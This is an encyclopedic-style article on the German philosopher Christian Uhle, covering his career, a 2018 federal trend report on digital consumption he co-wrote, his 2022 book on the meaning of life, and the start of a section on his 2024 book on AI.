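# Christian Uhle: career and works of a German philosopher and author

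## Education, research posts and work in broadcasting

Christian Uhle, born in 1988, is a German philosopher and author who lives in Berlin. He mainly writes and presents philosophy for people without training in the subject. The German publisher S. Fischer has published two of his books: *Wozu das alles?* (2022), on the meaning of life, and *Künstliche Intelligenz und echtes Leben* (2024), on artificial intelligence. He has also done research on sustainability, advised a philosophy series for the Franco-German broadcaster arte, taught at a university and given talks and workshops.

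Most public information about Uhle's career comes from two short biographies, neither of them a strong source. One is S. Fischer's author note on its English page for *Artificial Intelligence and Real Life* (2024), the title under which the publisher offers foreign rights to his second book. Publishers write such notes to help sell books. The other is *Christian Uhle*, an entry on The Org, a website that compiles professional profiles. Such sites generally assemble their entries from what people have posted about themselves. The Org's entry lists the second book as forthcoming, so it predates the book's publication on 9 October 2024.

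### Studies and research posts

According to The Org, Uhle holds a bachelor's degree in philosophy and physics from the University of Münster and a master's degree in philosophy from the Humboldt University in Berlin. The Org gives no years for either degree and lists no doctorate. Its entry is the only evidence for his education, as S. Fischer's note describes him as having done academic research but omits where he studied.

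The earliest dated step in Uhle's working life is from 2015, the year he turned 27, when he became self-employed as a philosopher, "futurist" and speaker. He runs workshops, advises organisations and offers individuals what The Org calls "philosophical reflection space", presumably some form of guided conversation. The Org says he has freelanced ever since, so at least some of his other posts probably overlapped with this work.

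The Org lists Uhle as having done research at two institutes, adelphi and the Institute for Ecological Economy Research (IÖW), and led projects at a Berlin literary centre, but gives no dates. It also shows the logo of Deutsche Bahn, Germany's national railway company, among his previous companies, without describing what he did there.

adelphi is a Berlin research and consulting organisation that works on environmental policy, often for public bodies. Some of that work consists of turning research into material for a wider public. In adelphi's *Further developing the Denkwerkstatt Konsum for multipliers in teaching*, for example, the organisation describes helping the Federal Environment Agency to expand a website on sustainable consumption for teachers, climate protection managers, activists and journalists. The site offers teaching materials, games, videos and calculators for carbon emissions.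 Nothing connects Uhle with that website, but it gives an idea of the work his employer did.

A small inference links Uhle to a particular adelphi project. adelphi's *Konsum 4.0* summarises a study for the same agency on how digital technology changes what people buy. The resulting trend report, Kahlenborn, Keppner and colleagues' *Die Zukunft im Blick*, lists "Uhle, Christian" third among its five authors. The agency's publication details do not identify this Uhle as the philosopher, but he very probably is, because the name, institute and subject all match. If so, the report is the best outside support for The Org's claim that he worked at adelphi.

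The IÖW describes its work as practice-oriented sustainability research, aimed at an economy that "enables a good life and preserves natural resources". It has existed since at least August 1986, when, a few months after the Chernobyl reactor accident, it published a study with another environmental institute, the Öko-Institut, on how Germany could give up nuclear power. The IÖW treats the "good life", a long-standing philosophical term for a life that goes well for the person living it, as a goal of economic policy. A philosophy graduate could plausibly fit into this kind of research, because whether people should consume less, or differently, depends partly on what they need to live well. There is no record of what Uhle worked on at the institute.

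According to S. Fischer's note, Uhle studied "social transformations" as an academic and made his views public in numerous lectures and guest articles. If the note is accurate, he was doing research and addressing the public at the same time, which fits the early start of his freelance work. The study for the Federal Environment Agency dealt with the effect of digital products on everyday consumption, and his second book continues the subject by covering their effect on everyday life more broadly. He does not explain in either biography why he chose to build his career around the general public.

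According to The Org, Uhle led a project at the Literaturforum im Brecht-Haus, a literary centre in the Berlin building where the playwright Bertolt Brecht last lived. The Org does not give the project's title. Temporal Communities' *Literaturforum im Brecht-Haus*, a page from a Berlin research group on literature, describes the centre as a platform for debate about the role of art and culture in society. The centre holds symposia and conferences, and runs workshops and readings for new writers. Since it mainly holds public events, Uhle's job probably involved organising some, but this is a guess.

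### "Streetphilosophy" and the question of presenting

Uhle's best-documented work in broadcasting is for "Streetphilosophy", a documentary series that arte launched on its website in 2017. According to Gralon's online article *Streetphilosophy*, each episode is a 27-minute film, made in Berlin, that starts from a philosophical question and explores a key concept. The makers wanted to reach people who find philosophy too abstract, so they took the discussion into the street to make it more concrete.

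S. Fischer calls Uhle the philosophical adviser to the series, and The Org lists philosophical consulting for arte among his earlier work. Both accounts may come from Uhle himself. The role is an editorial one behind the camera, and an adviser to this type of programme would normally help choose the questions, suggest thinkers and arguments, and check that the script treats them fairly. It is unclear from either biography whether Uhle did all of this, or for how many episodes.

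In its note on Uhle, his publisher S. Fischer credits him with hosting "several events series", which probably means live evenings in front of an audience, but gives no name, venue or date for any of them. Neither S. Fischer nor The Org names a television or radio programme that Uhle has presented, though both had every reason to mention one. S. Fischer's publicity for his second book includes a quotation from Deutschlandfunk Kultur, a national public radio station, but this is a reviewer's praise for the book, given by Vera Linß on the programme "Studio 9", and is not evidence that Uhle worked at the station.

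On 22 June 2023, Uhle was the guest on episode 136 of Big Careers, Small Children, an English-language podcast about careers and parenthood from the organisation Leaders Plus. In *Christian Uhle* (2023), he and the host, Verena Hefti, discussed why so many jobs are unfulfilling, what people can do about it, and whether someone who lacks a sense of purpose should look for the meaning of life. The show notes quote him as saying, "We all experience different types of meaning in our lives". He was talking about what makes an individual's life worthwhile or significant, rather than a purpose of human life or the universe as a whole. The conversation shows how he applies philosophy to working life, which is presumably what organisations hire him to do.

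### Teaching and talks since 2022

According to The Org, Uhle began working as an author for S. Fischer in April 2022. In 2023 he became a lecturer at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), a large technical university in south-west Germany, teaching on the effects of digitalisation and AI on meaning in life. The Org is again the only source, and it is unclear how large the job was. At a German university, "lecturer" can refer to a salaried post or to a *Lehrauftrag*, a contract to teach a single course for a modest fee. The second seems more likely for a freelance author with a practice in Berlin. The subject he taught combines the themes of his first and second books, a year before the second came out.

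The Literaturhaus Hamburg invited Uhle to be a guest at its *Philosophisches Café* and discuss artificial intelligence, the subject of his second book. The philosopher and author Wolfram Eilenberger moderated the evening, which was also offered as a livestream. According to the organiser's announcement, reproduced on the German events website Rausgegangen, the discussion would cover what machine intelligence is, what rules and values it follows, and whether AI might offer a way out of the "hamster wheels of everyday life". The listing is undated, but the organiser called the AI book his latest, so the event took place around or after the book's publication in October 2024.

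As of late 2024, Uhle was an author, freelance speaker and consultant with a teaching role at KIT. Neither biography covers anything later, so it is unclear whether he still teaches there in 2026 or is writing a third book.

### Public philosophy in Germany

Television had already made a few philosophers famous when Uhle entered the field. From the early 2000s the public broadcaster ZDF ran "Das Philosophische Quartett", a late-night discussion in which Peter Sloterdijk and Rüdiger Safranski hosted two prominent guests. It ended in May 2012 with its 63rd edition. As Stol.it's *Die Kunst des Aufhörens* reported at the time, ZDF gave the role of television philosopher to Richard David Precht, then 47, whom some considered sharper and more telegenic than Sloterdijk, who was nearly 65.

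Precht, born in 1964, was already a bestselling author when his programme, "Precht", began in September 2012. According to the Frankfurt Book Fair's biography, he received a doctorate from Cologne in 1994, worked for five years as a research assistant on a cognitive psychology project, and wrote a philosophy book for general readers that spent years on the non-fiction bestseller list. The production company Interscience Film describes the programme as a 45-minute conversation with one prominent guest about a single question of current concern, broadcast on Sundays six times a year. Looking back after ten years in *Gespräche, die nach Erkenntnis streben*, the ZDF department head Arens partly credited the programme with making Precht's name known to every intellectually and politically interested person in Germany. A broadcaster is bound to think well of its own programme, but it is hard to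 dispute that a regular slot under one's own name brings a kind of recognition that advising or guest appearances do not.

Gert Scobel reached a similar position from journalism. Born in 1959, he is a science journalist and a professor of philosophy at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences. *About Gert Scobel*, a biography from the Cologne philosophy festival phil.COLOGNE, lists a weekly science programme, "scobel", which he hosted from 2008 to 2025. It also lists a YouTube channel of the same name for the broadcaster 3sat, which ran from 2020 to 2024 and won a Grimme Online Award, a German prize for online journalism, in 2022. Uhle is a generation younger than both men. He has no programme of his own on record and no professorship, and his work is spread over books, talks, consulting and teaching.

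Live events have become a second route to the public. In *Wie viel Festival verträgt die Philosophie?*, a column for the science magazine *Spektrum*, Warkus describes festivals that now fill theatres and concert halls, and considers what philosophy gains and loses as a result. The programme for the fourteenth Cologne festival, held in June 2026, offered philosophy as "orientation" when many people see the future as a threat (phil.COLOGNE, 2026). S. Fischer uses the same word in the subtitle of Uhle's second book. AI had a prominent place at the festival that year. In *At phil.COLOGNE 2026*, Mühlhoff (2026) lists a "long night" on AI on 12 June, with Scobel as moderator and Mühlhoff among five speakers. That morning Mühlhoff had also spoken to upper-secondary students about AI and "the new fascism". His approach is far more political than Uhle's, which focuses on daily life. Uhle was not on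 the evening's panel, but the subject of his second book was by then drawing festival audiences.

In the abstract of his talk *Verzerrt, zensiert und aufgeweicht*, the philosopher Hübl grants that philosophy has never been more popular with the German public, with two successful magazines and many broadcasts, but complains that the media have turned it into a caricature. He says this is partly because anyone may use the job title "philosopher", just as anyone may call themselves a detective, so life coaches, journalists and commentators on the spirit of the age all adopt it. The deeper cause, he argues, is a conflict between what the media want and what philosophy is. If The Org lists his degrees correctly, Uhle studied philosophy at two universities, so the complaint about the job title hardly applies to him. Yet some of what he sells, such as forecasts about the future and guided reflection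 for individuals, is close to the work Hübl wants to keep separate from philosophy. Since Uhle is also a freelancer without a university chair, his books are therefore the better place to judge how much philosophy the public is getting.

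## The government report on digital consumption

*Konsum 4.0: Wie Digitalisierung den Konsum verändert* ("Consumption 4.0: how digitalisation changes consumption") is a trend report published by the Federal Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt) and dated April 2018. Trend reports describe an emerging development and estimate its likely effects so that policymakers can act early. Kahlenborn and colleagues wrote this one because they saw a gap in environmental policy. None of the seven fields of action in the federal government's Digital Agenda for 2014 to 2017 was environmental, and the few existing studies dealt mostly with industry rather than shoppers.

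The imprint lists Walter Kahlenborn, Benno Keppner, Christian Uhle, Stephan Richter and Tobias Jetzke as authors but does not show who wrote which part, so the claims below are attributed to all five. Uhle's post at adelphi suggests that he is the philosopher, as does a small clue in the text. The report treats "Konsum 4.0" as a cluster concept, an idea it credits to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Such a term has blurred edges, and its cases have overlapping features but no single feature common to all. This is unusual in a report on shopping and the environment, and it suggests that someone on the team knew philosophy.

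### Method

The report borrows the "customer journey" from marketing, meaning the series of steps a person goes through in buying something. It lists seven steps: noticing a need, looking for information, comparing the alternatives, deciding, paying, obtaining the product and using it. It then leaves out the last step because it defines consumption narrowly as buying. The Umweltbundesamt's publication page describes the study as covering the use of products too, but this is true mainly of the chapter on virtual reality.

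The report's analysis had three parts. The first described the trend, using software to sort specialist literature and Google search results. The second went through fixed lists of environmental categories and assessed whether digital shopping would make each better or worse. For direct effects, such as the electricity a device uses, it used the agency's own simplified scheme, VERUM, which has five general types of burden and 15 specific ones. For indirect effects, which come about through intermediate steps such as a change in lifestyle, the report introduced a new list covering population, space, the economy, science and technology, politics and culture. The third part, devised for the project, was deliberately looser. It identified what was new about a technology and considered where it might lead.

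The report relies on organised judgement and was not meant to model the effects in numbers. Its diagrams show only whether something will probably rise, fall or go either way, so readers cannot use them to weigh a large saving against a small drawback. Many of the figures describe the market of the time and come from trade associations, consultancies and companies with something to sell. The report also wrongly lists YouTube, which belongs to Google, as a Microsoft division, and it gives no source for its claim that information and communication systems already use 10% of the world's energy production.

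### The stages of a purchase

Personalised advertising can strengthen the wish to buy. According to Kahlenborn and colleagues, advertisers on Facebook could choose their audience by about 100 characteristics, including housing and ethnicity, some of which the company inferred from other data. Several thousand firms traded in personal data, and some held detailed records on more than a billion people. An advertiser who knows what a person fears or longs for can create a new need, and the person cannot tell that the message is tailored. Kahlenborn and colleagues expect consumption to rise as a result. Better matching should also prevent some purchases that people regret, but they think too few to cancel out the increase. They give no figures for either effect, and they concede in another chapter that household budgets set a limit. Some of the advertising may only move spending from one brand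 to another.

The report's most hopeful example of a digital aid to finding information is the "green app". ToxFox lets a shopper scan the barcode on a cosmetic product and see at once whether it contains harmful substances. It had about 800,000 regular users, who made some 16,000 scans a day, or one scan per user every 50 days. The report acknowledges that such apps had achieved little so far. In 2015 Google's app shop offered 262 of them, most with very few downloads. The report still rates their potential as high, because many people say they want to buy greener products but give up when finding the information takes too long.

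Contactless payment changed how people paid in shops by letting them hold a card or phone close to the terminal. About a fifth of German credit card terminals accepted it, and payments under €25 needed neither a PIN nor a signature. The authors argue that people who no longer handle cash have a weaker sense of what they are spending and so tend to spend more. They weigh this against fewer trips to the bank in rural areas and apps that show users where their money has gone. They expect demand to grow overall, though not necessarily within Germany.

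Their stranger, longer-range idea is that if tiny automatic payments cost almost nothing, a noisy vehicle could compensate everyone it disturbs as it drives past, so whoever caused the damage would finally bear the cost. They raise the political philosopher Michael Sandel's objection that a charge can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage, because people feel they have paid for the right to do it.

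The environmental effect of delivery depends almost entirely on how many parcels share a journey. In Berlin and Munich, Amazon already delivered some goods within an hour for an extra fee, which left drivers no time to wait for more orders from the same street. In the countryside, one delivery round can replace many shopping trips by car. The Umweltbundesamt's press release for the report, *Digitalisation can make consumption more sustainable* (2019), says that ordering online in rural areas "often saves" carbon dioxide, while the report itself only calls a saving quite possible. City dwellers who would have walked or cycled to the shop save nothing. Returns add to the traffic as well. Customers sent 250 million parcels back to German online retailers in 2011, and return rates of nearly 50% were common in fashion. The report predicted that online shopping would increase transport at first,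 but that this might reverse within five to ten years, between about 2023 and 2028.

Virtual reality is the report's main example for the use of products. A 360-degree video can contain up to 20 times as much data as an ordinary one, and family members who share a television would each need their own headset. But a single headset that adds virtual objects to a real room might one day replace every screen in the house. Kahlenborn and colleagues also imagine people who spend most of their lives in virtual worlds. Such people would have little use for physical status symbols, which would save resources, but they might also stop caring about a ruined landscape if they could cover it with a virtual forest. The report does not predict which effect would be larger.

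The internet makes it easier for people to sell or lend products they have finished using. Several studies cited in the report found large environmental benefits from this, because things stay in use for longer. Part of the benefit disappears when people spend the money they save on something else, which economists call a rebound effect.

### The Dash Button

The Dash Button was a small device for reordering one household product, such as washing powder or nappies. Amazon had sold it in Germany since autumn 2016 for €4.99. The owner connected it to the home Wi-Fi, chose the product and a fixed quantity in Amazon's app, and stuck the button wherever it was handy. Amazon already had the owner's address and payment details, so a single press triggered the order, payment and delivery.

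Buyers chose a product once, when they set up the button. After that, they no longer looked for information, compared alternatives or went through a payment. They only had to notice that the packet was nearly empty and press the button. Amazon was working on automating the noticing too, with a service that let manufacturers build automatic reordering into printers and washing machines. The report quotes an Amazon vice-president who imagined a light bulb arriving at the door half an hour before the old one failed.

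They considered the device itself a minor environmental burden, though making it used materials and energy and it ended up as electronic waste. The button could even reduce delivery trips, because people press it before they run out, which gives the retailer time to combine several orders.

Kahlenborn and colleagues worried that people would buy more. Someone who forgets to buy rinse aid does without it for a while, and someone who is running low uses less. A steady supply prevents both of these reductions in use. Buyers also no longer see the alternatives, so they have little idea of current prices. Kahlenborn and colleagues conclude that "instant shopping", their term for buttons, automatic orders, subscriptions and very fast delivery, will probably raise demand. Their reasoning is plausible, but they cite no data on what owners of the button bought.

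They also thought a better button was possible. Amazon's button tied the customer to one brand, but a more flexible one could look for the cheapest eggs, or organic ones, with each order. The retailer would then act as what they call a consumption agent, buying on the customer's behalf. This is a problem for environmental policy, because a campaign for greener shopping has nobody to address if an algorithm does the shopping, and the algorithm's owner may put its own interests first.

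In January 2019 a German court banned the Dash Button. The Umweltbundesamt added a note about the ruling to its publication page. The note doesn't give the court's reasons or name the manufacturer, but Amazon's was the only such button on sale to German consumers when the report was written. Amazon has since dropped the product completely and, according to the note, planned to concentrate on virtual dash buttons instead. The report had anticipated these too. A virtual button needs no plastic case or battery of its own, but it shortens a purchase just as much, so the ruling did little to address the report's main concern.

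### Policy options and research gaps

According to the report, too much was uncertain in 2018 to answer its main question, whether digital shopping would help or harm the environment overall. Instant shopping, personalised advertising, digital payment and virtual reality all seemed likely to increase consumption, while second-hand sales, sharing and green apps could reduce it. The headline of the agency's press release is more optimistic, although its text also calls the outcome open. The report also raises a more basic question behind both tendencies, which is whether people will use digital technology to think harder about their choices or to avoid making them.

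The report's most ambitious proposal is a digital "green adviser", which would combine the scattered green apps in one assistant. It would accompany a person through every purchase, suggest repairs instead of replacements and, if the person wishes, place the orders. Today it would be called a personal AI, an assistant that helps one user with everyday tasks and decisions. The authors insist that it must have no connection with any business that profits from sales. They also advise the government to stop encouraging more small apps and to discuss how to merge the existing ones with popular conventional apps. Such a merger is hard to reconcile with the adviser's independence, since popular apps usually belong to companies that earn money from advertising or sales. The adviser also raises a privacy problem, because it would know everything a person buys and so hold the kind of profile that the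 authors fear in the hands of advertisers.

They also forecast a commercial counterpart, AI personal assistants from companies such as Google that would advise people as they shop. The forecast of AI assistants has come true. PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026) that Google's AI assistant had more than a billion monthly users. They further claimed that the suppliers' interest in sales could lead people to consume more. This is the claim that matters for the environment, and it can't be tested with user numbers.

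Several other proposals would place duties on companies. Firms that use personal data to sell products would have to use the same methods to tell customers about the products' environmental effects, because the report argues that more information helps only if it is as well targeted as the advertising. The report also describes the data advantage of internet companies as a way of shifting costs onto the public, since the companies keep the profits while the state deals with the consequences, including false information about climate change. Internet providers should therefore help teach their customers to use digital media responsibly.

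The remaining measures are more modest. Kahlenborn and colleagues suggest pilot projects for sharing and wider obligations on sellers to take back used goods, which could travel on the same vans that deliver new ones. They also want talks with manufacturers about custom-made products, which are harder to recycle and to hold to environmental standards, and lessons on sustainable consumption as part of digital education. Many of these ideas amount to a workshop, a discussion group or a position paper. That is normal for a trend report, which is meant to raise a subject early, but it leaves open who would pay for the larger schemes and what they would achieve.

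The list of research gaps shows how much of the report is guesswork. The open questions include how far virtual goods can replace physical ones, how delivery drones would affect wildlife and noise levels, and how to design sharing so that people do not spend the savings on more goods. It is also unclear which data from digital devices environmental agencies could use without violating privacy, and what would happen to parks and beaches if automatic payment made it easy to charge for them. Another question is whether environmental policy should itself use influencers and personalised messages, which is in tension with the report's criticism of manipulation. The report acknowledges the risk, noting that people judge attempts to manipulate them more harshly when the cause is sustainability, because such campaigns depend on trust.

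The first item on the list is what people will do with the time that digital shopping saves them. They might work longer and spend the extra income, or use the time for leisure, from long-haul flights to computer games. The environmental effect depends on which they choose, and the authors could not say which that would be. In his 2024 book, Uhle also examines saving time as one of the technology promises, which are claims that a new product will improve people's lives.

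## The 2022 book on the meaning of life

*Wozu das alles? Eine philosophische Reise zum Sinn des Lebens* came out in hardback on 27 April 2022 and runs to almost 500 pages. The main title literally means "What is all this for?", and the publisher translates it a little more loosely as *What's it all about?* The German National Library's catalogue record in the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek, *Wozu das alles?* (2022), has three subject keywords, which translate as life's meaning, the conduct of life and philosophy. The second keyword suggests that the cataloguers saw the book partly as practical guidance.

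S. Fischer's rights page for Uhle's *What's it all about?* (2022) has a summary of the book, written as a sales text, which gives his question and conclusion but little of the reasoning between them. The notes to his 2023 podcast interview add a statement that is presumably his own. Any reconstruction of his argument from these two sources is tentative, since a book of this length may include steps and qualifications that neither mentions.

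### The question

According to S. Fischer, most people sooner or later ask what life is about and what is really worthwhile. The question may arise after a death, a misfortune or a crisis such as the pandemic, which was in its third year when the book appeared, or on an ordinary day at work. S. Fischer adds that "offers of meaning sprout up all over the place", so people struggle to tell a well-founded answer from nonsense. Uhle proposes philosophy as a guide.

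The question can also come to someone whose life is going well. Leo Tolstoy describes this in *A Confession*, and Wittwer retells the case in *Raatzsch*, a review of a book by the philosopher Richard Raatzsch. Tolstoy was healthy, happily married and unusually fit for his age when he suddenly began to fear that his life had no point. Raatzsch concludes that Tolstoy was not asking a genuine question, so there can be no genuine answer, although people may respond to it in symbolic ways. S. Fischer says that Uhle provides answers, so Uhle has to disagree with Raatzsch.

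It is also unclear how many people ask about the meaning of life. Thies (2019), in *Wer fragt nach dem Sinn des Lebens?*, rejects the common belief that all human beings, in every period and culture, have done so. S. Fischer's claim about "most people" is more cautious, but some psychological evidence casts doubt even on that. In a 2010 article on "existential indifference", the psychologist Tatjana Schnell reported on a representative sample of 603 people in Germany. About 61% found their lives meaningful and 4% were in a crisis of meaning. The remaining 35% had little sense of meaning and did not miss it. Some of them may still ask the question when a parent dies, but much of the time a third of Uhle's potential readers may not feel the need he writes about.

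### Meaning of life and meaning in life

Philosophers usually separate the question of the meaning *of* life as a whole from that of meaning *in* a single life. Thies calls the first metaphysical and the second ethical.

Knowing whether humanity has a purpose does not settle whether a person's life is meaningful, or vice versa. In "The Absurd" (1971), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines that another species has bred human beings for food. Humanity would then have a purpose, but learning of it would hardly make anyone's life more meaningful. Conversely, a nurse may lead a meaningful life in a universe that has no purpose.

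Uhle's conclusion only makes sense as a claim about meaning *in* life, whether or not he uses that term, although the book's subtitle announces a journey to the meaning *of* life and "wozu" asks for a purpose. A purpose of the universe would be the same for everybody, and no one could get more of it by changing jobs. S. Fischer's summary ends with the more personal claim that every one of us can find meaning in life. Uhle was also a guest on the Big Careers, Small Children episode *How to Find Meaning in Both Life & Work* (2023), whose notes follow the remark about different types of meaning with "we all have different sources of meaning in our lives".

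This shift from one question to the other is common. Another German book on the subject, published a few months after Uhle's (Patmos Verlag, 2022), moves explicitly from "Sinn des Lebens" (meaning of life) to "Sinn im Leben" (meaning in life) in a section of its opening chapter. In *Die geschrumpfte Sinnfrage* ("The Shrunken Question of Meaning"), Thies (2025) grants that a book by the philosopher Markus Rüther meets the highest academic standards but objects that it reduces the whole question to meaning in life and neglects the metaphysical side. The same objection would apply to Uhle if he says little about the universe and much about how to live. A reader in Tolstoy's position already has a family, work and success, and wants to know why any of it matters.

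### The argument

Put together, S. Fischer's summary and the podcast notes suggest an argument along these lines:

1. Death, crises and unsatisfying work lead people to ask what makes a life worthwhile.
2. Some answers are well founded and others are nonsense, and philosophy can tell them apart with help from psychology and sociology.
3. There are several types of meaning, and people find it in different sources.
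4. Everyone has access to at least one source that stands up to scrutiny.
5. So everyone can find meaning in life.

The conclusion depends on the fourth step, which appears in neither source. People can find meaning in friendship, research, religion and gardening, but someone may still have access to none of them. Having many ways to find meaning improves everyone's chances but does not guarantee that everyone will find it.

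Work is the most everyday of the settings S. Fischer mentions. A clerk who processes insurance claims might ask one Monday what it is all for, and a motivational coach might tell her that the universe chose her for this job. Under the second step, she should reject that answer because there is no reason to believe it. The third step is more useful to her. She might realise that a family with a flooded house depends on her doing the job quickly and fairly. If she instead works on advertising letters that nobody reads, she might find meaning with her colleagues, or outside the office in bringing up a child or singing in a choir. She might also conclude that she should resign.

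The question in the podcast notes is how people can *increase* the meaning in their lives, so Uhle seems to treat meaning as a matter of degree. This makes the conclusion easier to defend, because the clerk only has to find something that makes her life more worthwhile than it was, not discover a calling. But the fourth step assumes that she can do even this, which is uncertain if she works nights, cares for a sick parent and is in debt.

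### Where his answer stands among the theories

Some philosophers hold that meaning depends on a person's own attitudes. Richard Taylor gave the best-known version of this view in *Good and Evil* (1970), using the Greek myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever, though it rolled back down each time. Taylor imagines that the gods take pity on him and give him a strong desire to roll stones. His work still achieves nothing, but he is now doing exactly what he wants, and for Taylor this is all the meaning a life can have. On this view, the clerk could solve her problem by learning to love the advertising letters.

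Susan Wolf thinks this is too easy. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she argues that a person must love something that deserves to be loved. Meaning arises, in her words, when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Someone who lives only for a pet goldfish may be perfectly content, but Wolf doubts that such a life is meaningful. A doctor who does great good but is bored by it lacks the subjective attraction. The weak point of her account is that it needs a standard for which activities are objectively worthwhile, and Wolf admits that she has no satisfactory theory of this.

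The French writer Albert Camus describes the absurd as the mismatch between people's wish for the world to make sense and the lack of any response from the world. Onleihe's *Stehen Sie über der Absurdität des Lebens* (2021), a chapter from a popular German guide, opens with his description of how the feeling of absurdity begins. A man gets up, takes the tram, works, eats, works again and sleeps, in the same rhythm from Monday to Saturday, until one day he asks why. This closely resembles the clerk's Monday, but Camus does not suggest that the man look for a better source of meaning. In *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942), he rejects both suicide and religious faith as ways out and recommends living in open defiance of the absurd.

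Nagel agrees that life is absurd but gives a different reason. People cannot help taking their lives seriously, yet they can always step back and see everything they care about as arbitrary. He finds Camus's defiance self-pitying and suggests irony instead. Uhle can also use Nagel's point that many chains of reasons end satisfactorily within a life, since nobody needs a cosmic purpose to justify taking an aspirin for a headache. The clerk who pays for a family's repairs has a good enough reason to do it. But in Nagel's view, she cannot find a reason so large that she could never step back and doubt it.

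Uhle is probably closest to Wolf. His conclusion is far more hopeful than anything in Camus or Nagel, and S. Fischer's contrast between well-founded answers and nonsense fits badly with Taylor's idea that any strong desire can give life meaning. This evidence is not decisive, because even Taylor could dismiss a coach's advice as nonsense if it rested on false claims about the universe. Uhle's emphasis on different people having different sources of meaning could fit either Wolf's view or Taylor's, since Wolf also accepts that many different things are worth loving.

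Michael Zichy, a philosopher in Bonn, has since proposed an account that gives other people a larger role. Kathpress' *Den anderen wichtig sein* reports on a lecture he gave in Salzburg in August 2026, in which he called earlier theories largely unsatisfactory and argued that a meaningful life combines a person's own wishes, worthwhile activities and relationships with others. A private coin collection is a hard case for him. He counts it as meaningful if someone else could in principle benefit from it, but almost anything could pass that test. Wolf has less trouble with the collection, because she only has to ask whether coins are worth the collector's devotion.

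### Whether everyone can find meaning

The claim about "every single one of us" is the boldest in S. Fischer's summary and the easiest to attack, because meaning depends partly on circumstances that people do not choose. In *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (1933), Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied an Austrian village after its textile factory had closed and left most families without work. The villagers had all day to read, and the library stopped charging for loans, yet borrowing fell by almost half within two years. They had lost the daily structure and company of work as well as their wages, and many no longer had the energy for other activities. Telling such people that meaning is available to everyone risks blaming them for not finding it. Severe depression raises a similar problem, because it can take away the ability to care about anything.

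The strongest support for the opposing view comes from the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who survived several Nazi concentration camps. In the book known in English as *Man's Search for Meaning* (1946), he argues that people can find meaning through what they do, through what or whom they love and, when nothing else is left, through the attitude they take to suffering they cannot avoid. This last source of meaning would supply the missing fourth step, because in principle it is available in any circumstances. But Frankl's experience shows only that some people managed this in the camps, not that anyone could.

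The claim is easier to accept if it means only that no type of person is excluded from the start, so that meaning does not require genius, fame, wealth or religious belief. The Israeli philosopher Iddo Landau defends a similar idea in *Finding Meaning in an Imperfect World* (2017), arguing that many people think their lives meaningless only because they measure them against impossibly high standards. On this reading, the clerk need not compare herself with Einstein. The point is useful and probably true, but it does not help the unemployed of Marienthal, whose problem was a lack of work rather than excessively high standards.

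Neither S. Fischer's summary nor the podcast notes include a reply from Uhle to this objection. But S. Fischer lists sociology among the fields he uses, so he could both advise individuals on where to look for meaning and argue that society should make it easier to find. Unfulfilling jobs, for example, are partly the result of how employers organise work.

### The claim to be first

S. Fischer says that Uhle brings together current research from philosophy, psychology and sociology "for the first time". Philosophers had already written a great deal on the subject. Zichy's *Mattering to Others* cites a 34-page survey of philosophical work that Thaddeus Metz published in *Ethics* in 2002, and a German anthology, *Der Sinn des Lebens*, that reached its third edition in 2000. Metz later wrote *Meaning in Life* (2013), a systematic comparison of the main theories. According to Smilansky's *The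 Meaning of It All*, a review of Rivka Weinberg's book of the same name, the field was in a "Golden Age" by October 2026, at least in analytic philosophy.

Psychological research on meaning in life was also well established by 2022. Schnell had developed a questionnaire that measures 26 sources of meaning, from religion and social commitment to humour and love, and had published a textbook, *Psychologie des Lebenssinns*, in 2016. Uhle's remark about different sources of meaning echoes this kind of research, whether or not he took it from her. *How To Find Meaning In Life*, a podcast interview with Schnell by Sisyphus 55, covers how people get through existential crises and why belonging matters so much to well-being. Uhle's book has similar concerns, according to S. Fischer's description.

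Other writers had combined these disciplines long before. Roy Baumeister's *Meanings of Life* (1991) drew on psychology, sociology, history and anthropology. Jonathan Haidt's *The Happiness Hypothesis* (2006) is a clearer precedent, because Haidt wrote for general readers and used ancient philosophy, modern psychology and the sociologist Émile Durkheim's work on social ties. His final chapter also distinguishes the purpose of life from purpose within life.

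Taken literally, S. Fischer's claim is false. But Uhle may have been the first to present *current* research from all three fields to German general readers in one book, since Haidt relied mostly on ancient thinkers for his philosophy and Metz wrote for specialists. Publishers often make such claims. Suhrkamp, for example, advertised Rüther's academic study, *Sinn im Leben* (2023), as the first of its kind in German.

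### Editions and reception

S. Fischer reissued Uhle's *What's it all about?* as a paperback on 25 October 2023, eighteen months after the hardback. The description and the length of 496 pages are unchanged, so the text was probably not revised much, if at all. The paperback suggests that the publisher expected further demand, but many German non-fiction books get one, so it is weak evidence of how many copies the hardback sold.

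S. Fischer's pages for the two editions mention no sales figures, prizes, press reviews or translations. Publishers have good reason to advertise these, and the rights page for Uhle's second book includes press quotations and a foreign sale. The first book may have had successes that S. Fischer left out, but on this evidence it attracted less attention from critics and foreign publishers than the second. It did bring him at least one invitation from abroad. The English-language podcast recommended the book to listeners under its German title a year after publication.

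## The 2024 book on artificial intelligence

*Künstliche Intelligenz und echtes Leben* came out on 9 October 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It has 304 pages, almost 200 fewer than Uhle's first book. Its subtitle translates as "philosophical orientation for a good future".

S. Fischer's German description of Uhle's *Künstliche Intelligenz und echtes Leben* presents the book's question as whether AI can help people lead a better life, while its English rights page changes "better" to "meaningful". The difference matters because AI could easily improve life without making it more meaningful, as a dishwasher does. The English wording also ties the book more closely to Uhle's earlier work on meaning in life.

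Both descriptions list three promises about technology: smart apps will leave more time for the essentials, online dating will bring people closer together, and AI will offer relief and support around the clock. Smart apps and online dating were familiar long before ChatGPT, so the book is probably as much about digital technology in general as about AI. S. Fischer says that Uhle shows where such promises open up a more fulfilling life and where they lead people astray, but does not give his verdict on any of them. Marie-Luise Goldmann of the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* writes that he "takes prominent AI promises apart" and weighs up their potential to improve the world, which suggests that he distrusts the advertising more than the technology.

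### What "real life" might mean

S. Fischer uses the phrase "real life" only in the title and does not define it. The German word *echt* means "genuine", as in genuine leather or a true friend, so its opposite can be "fake" as well as "artificial".

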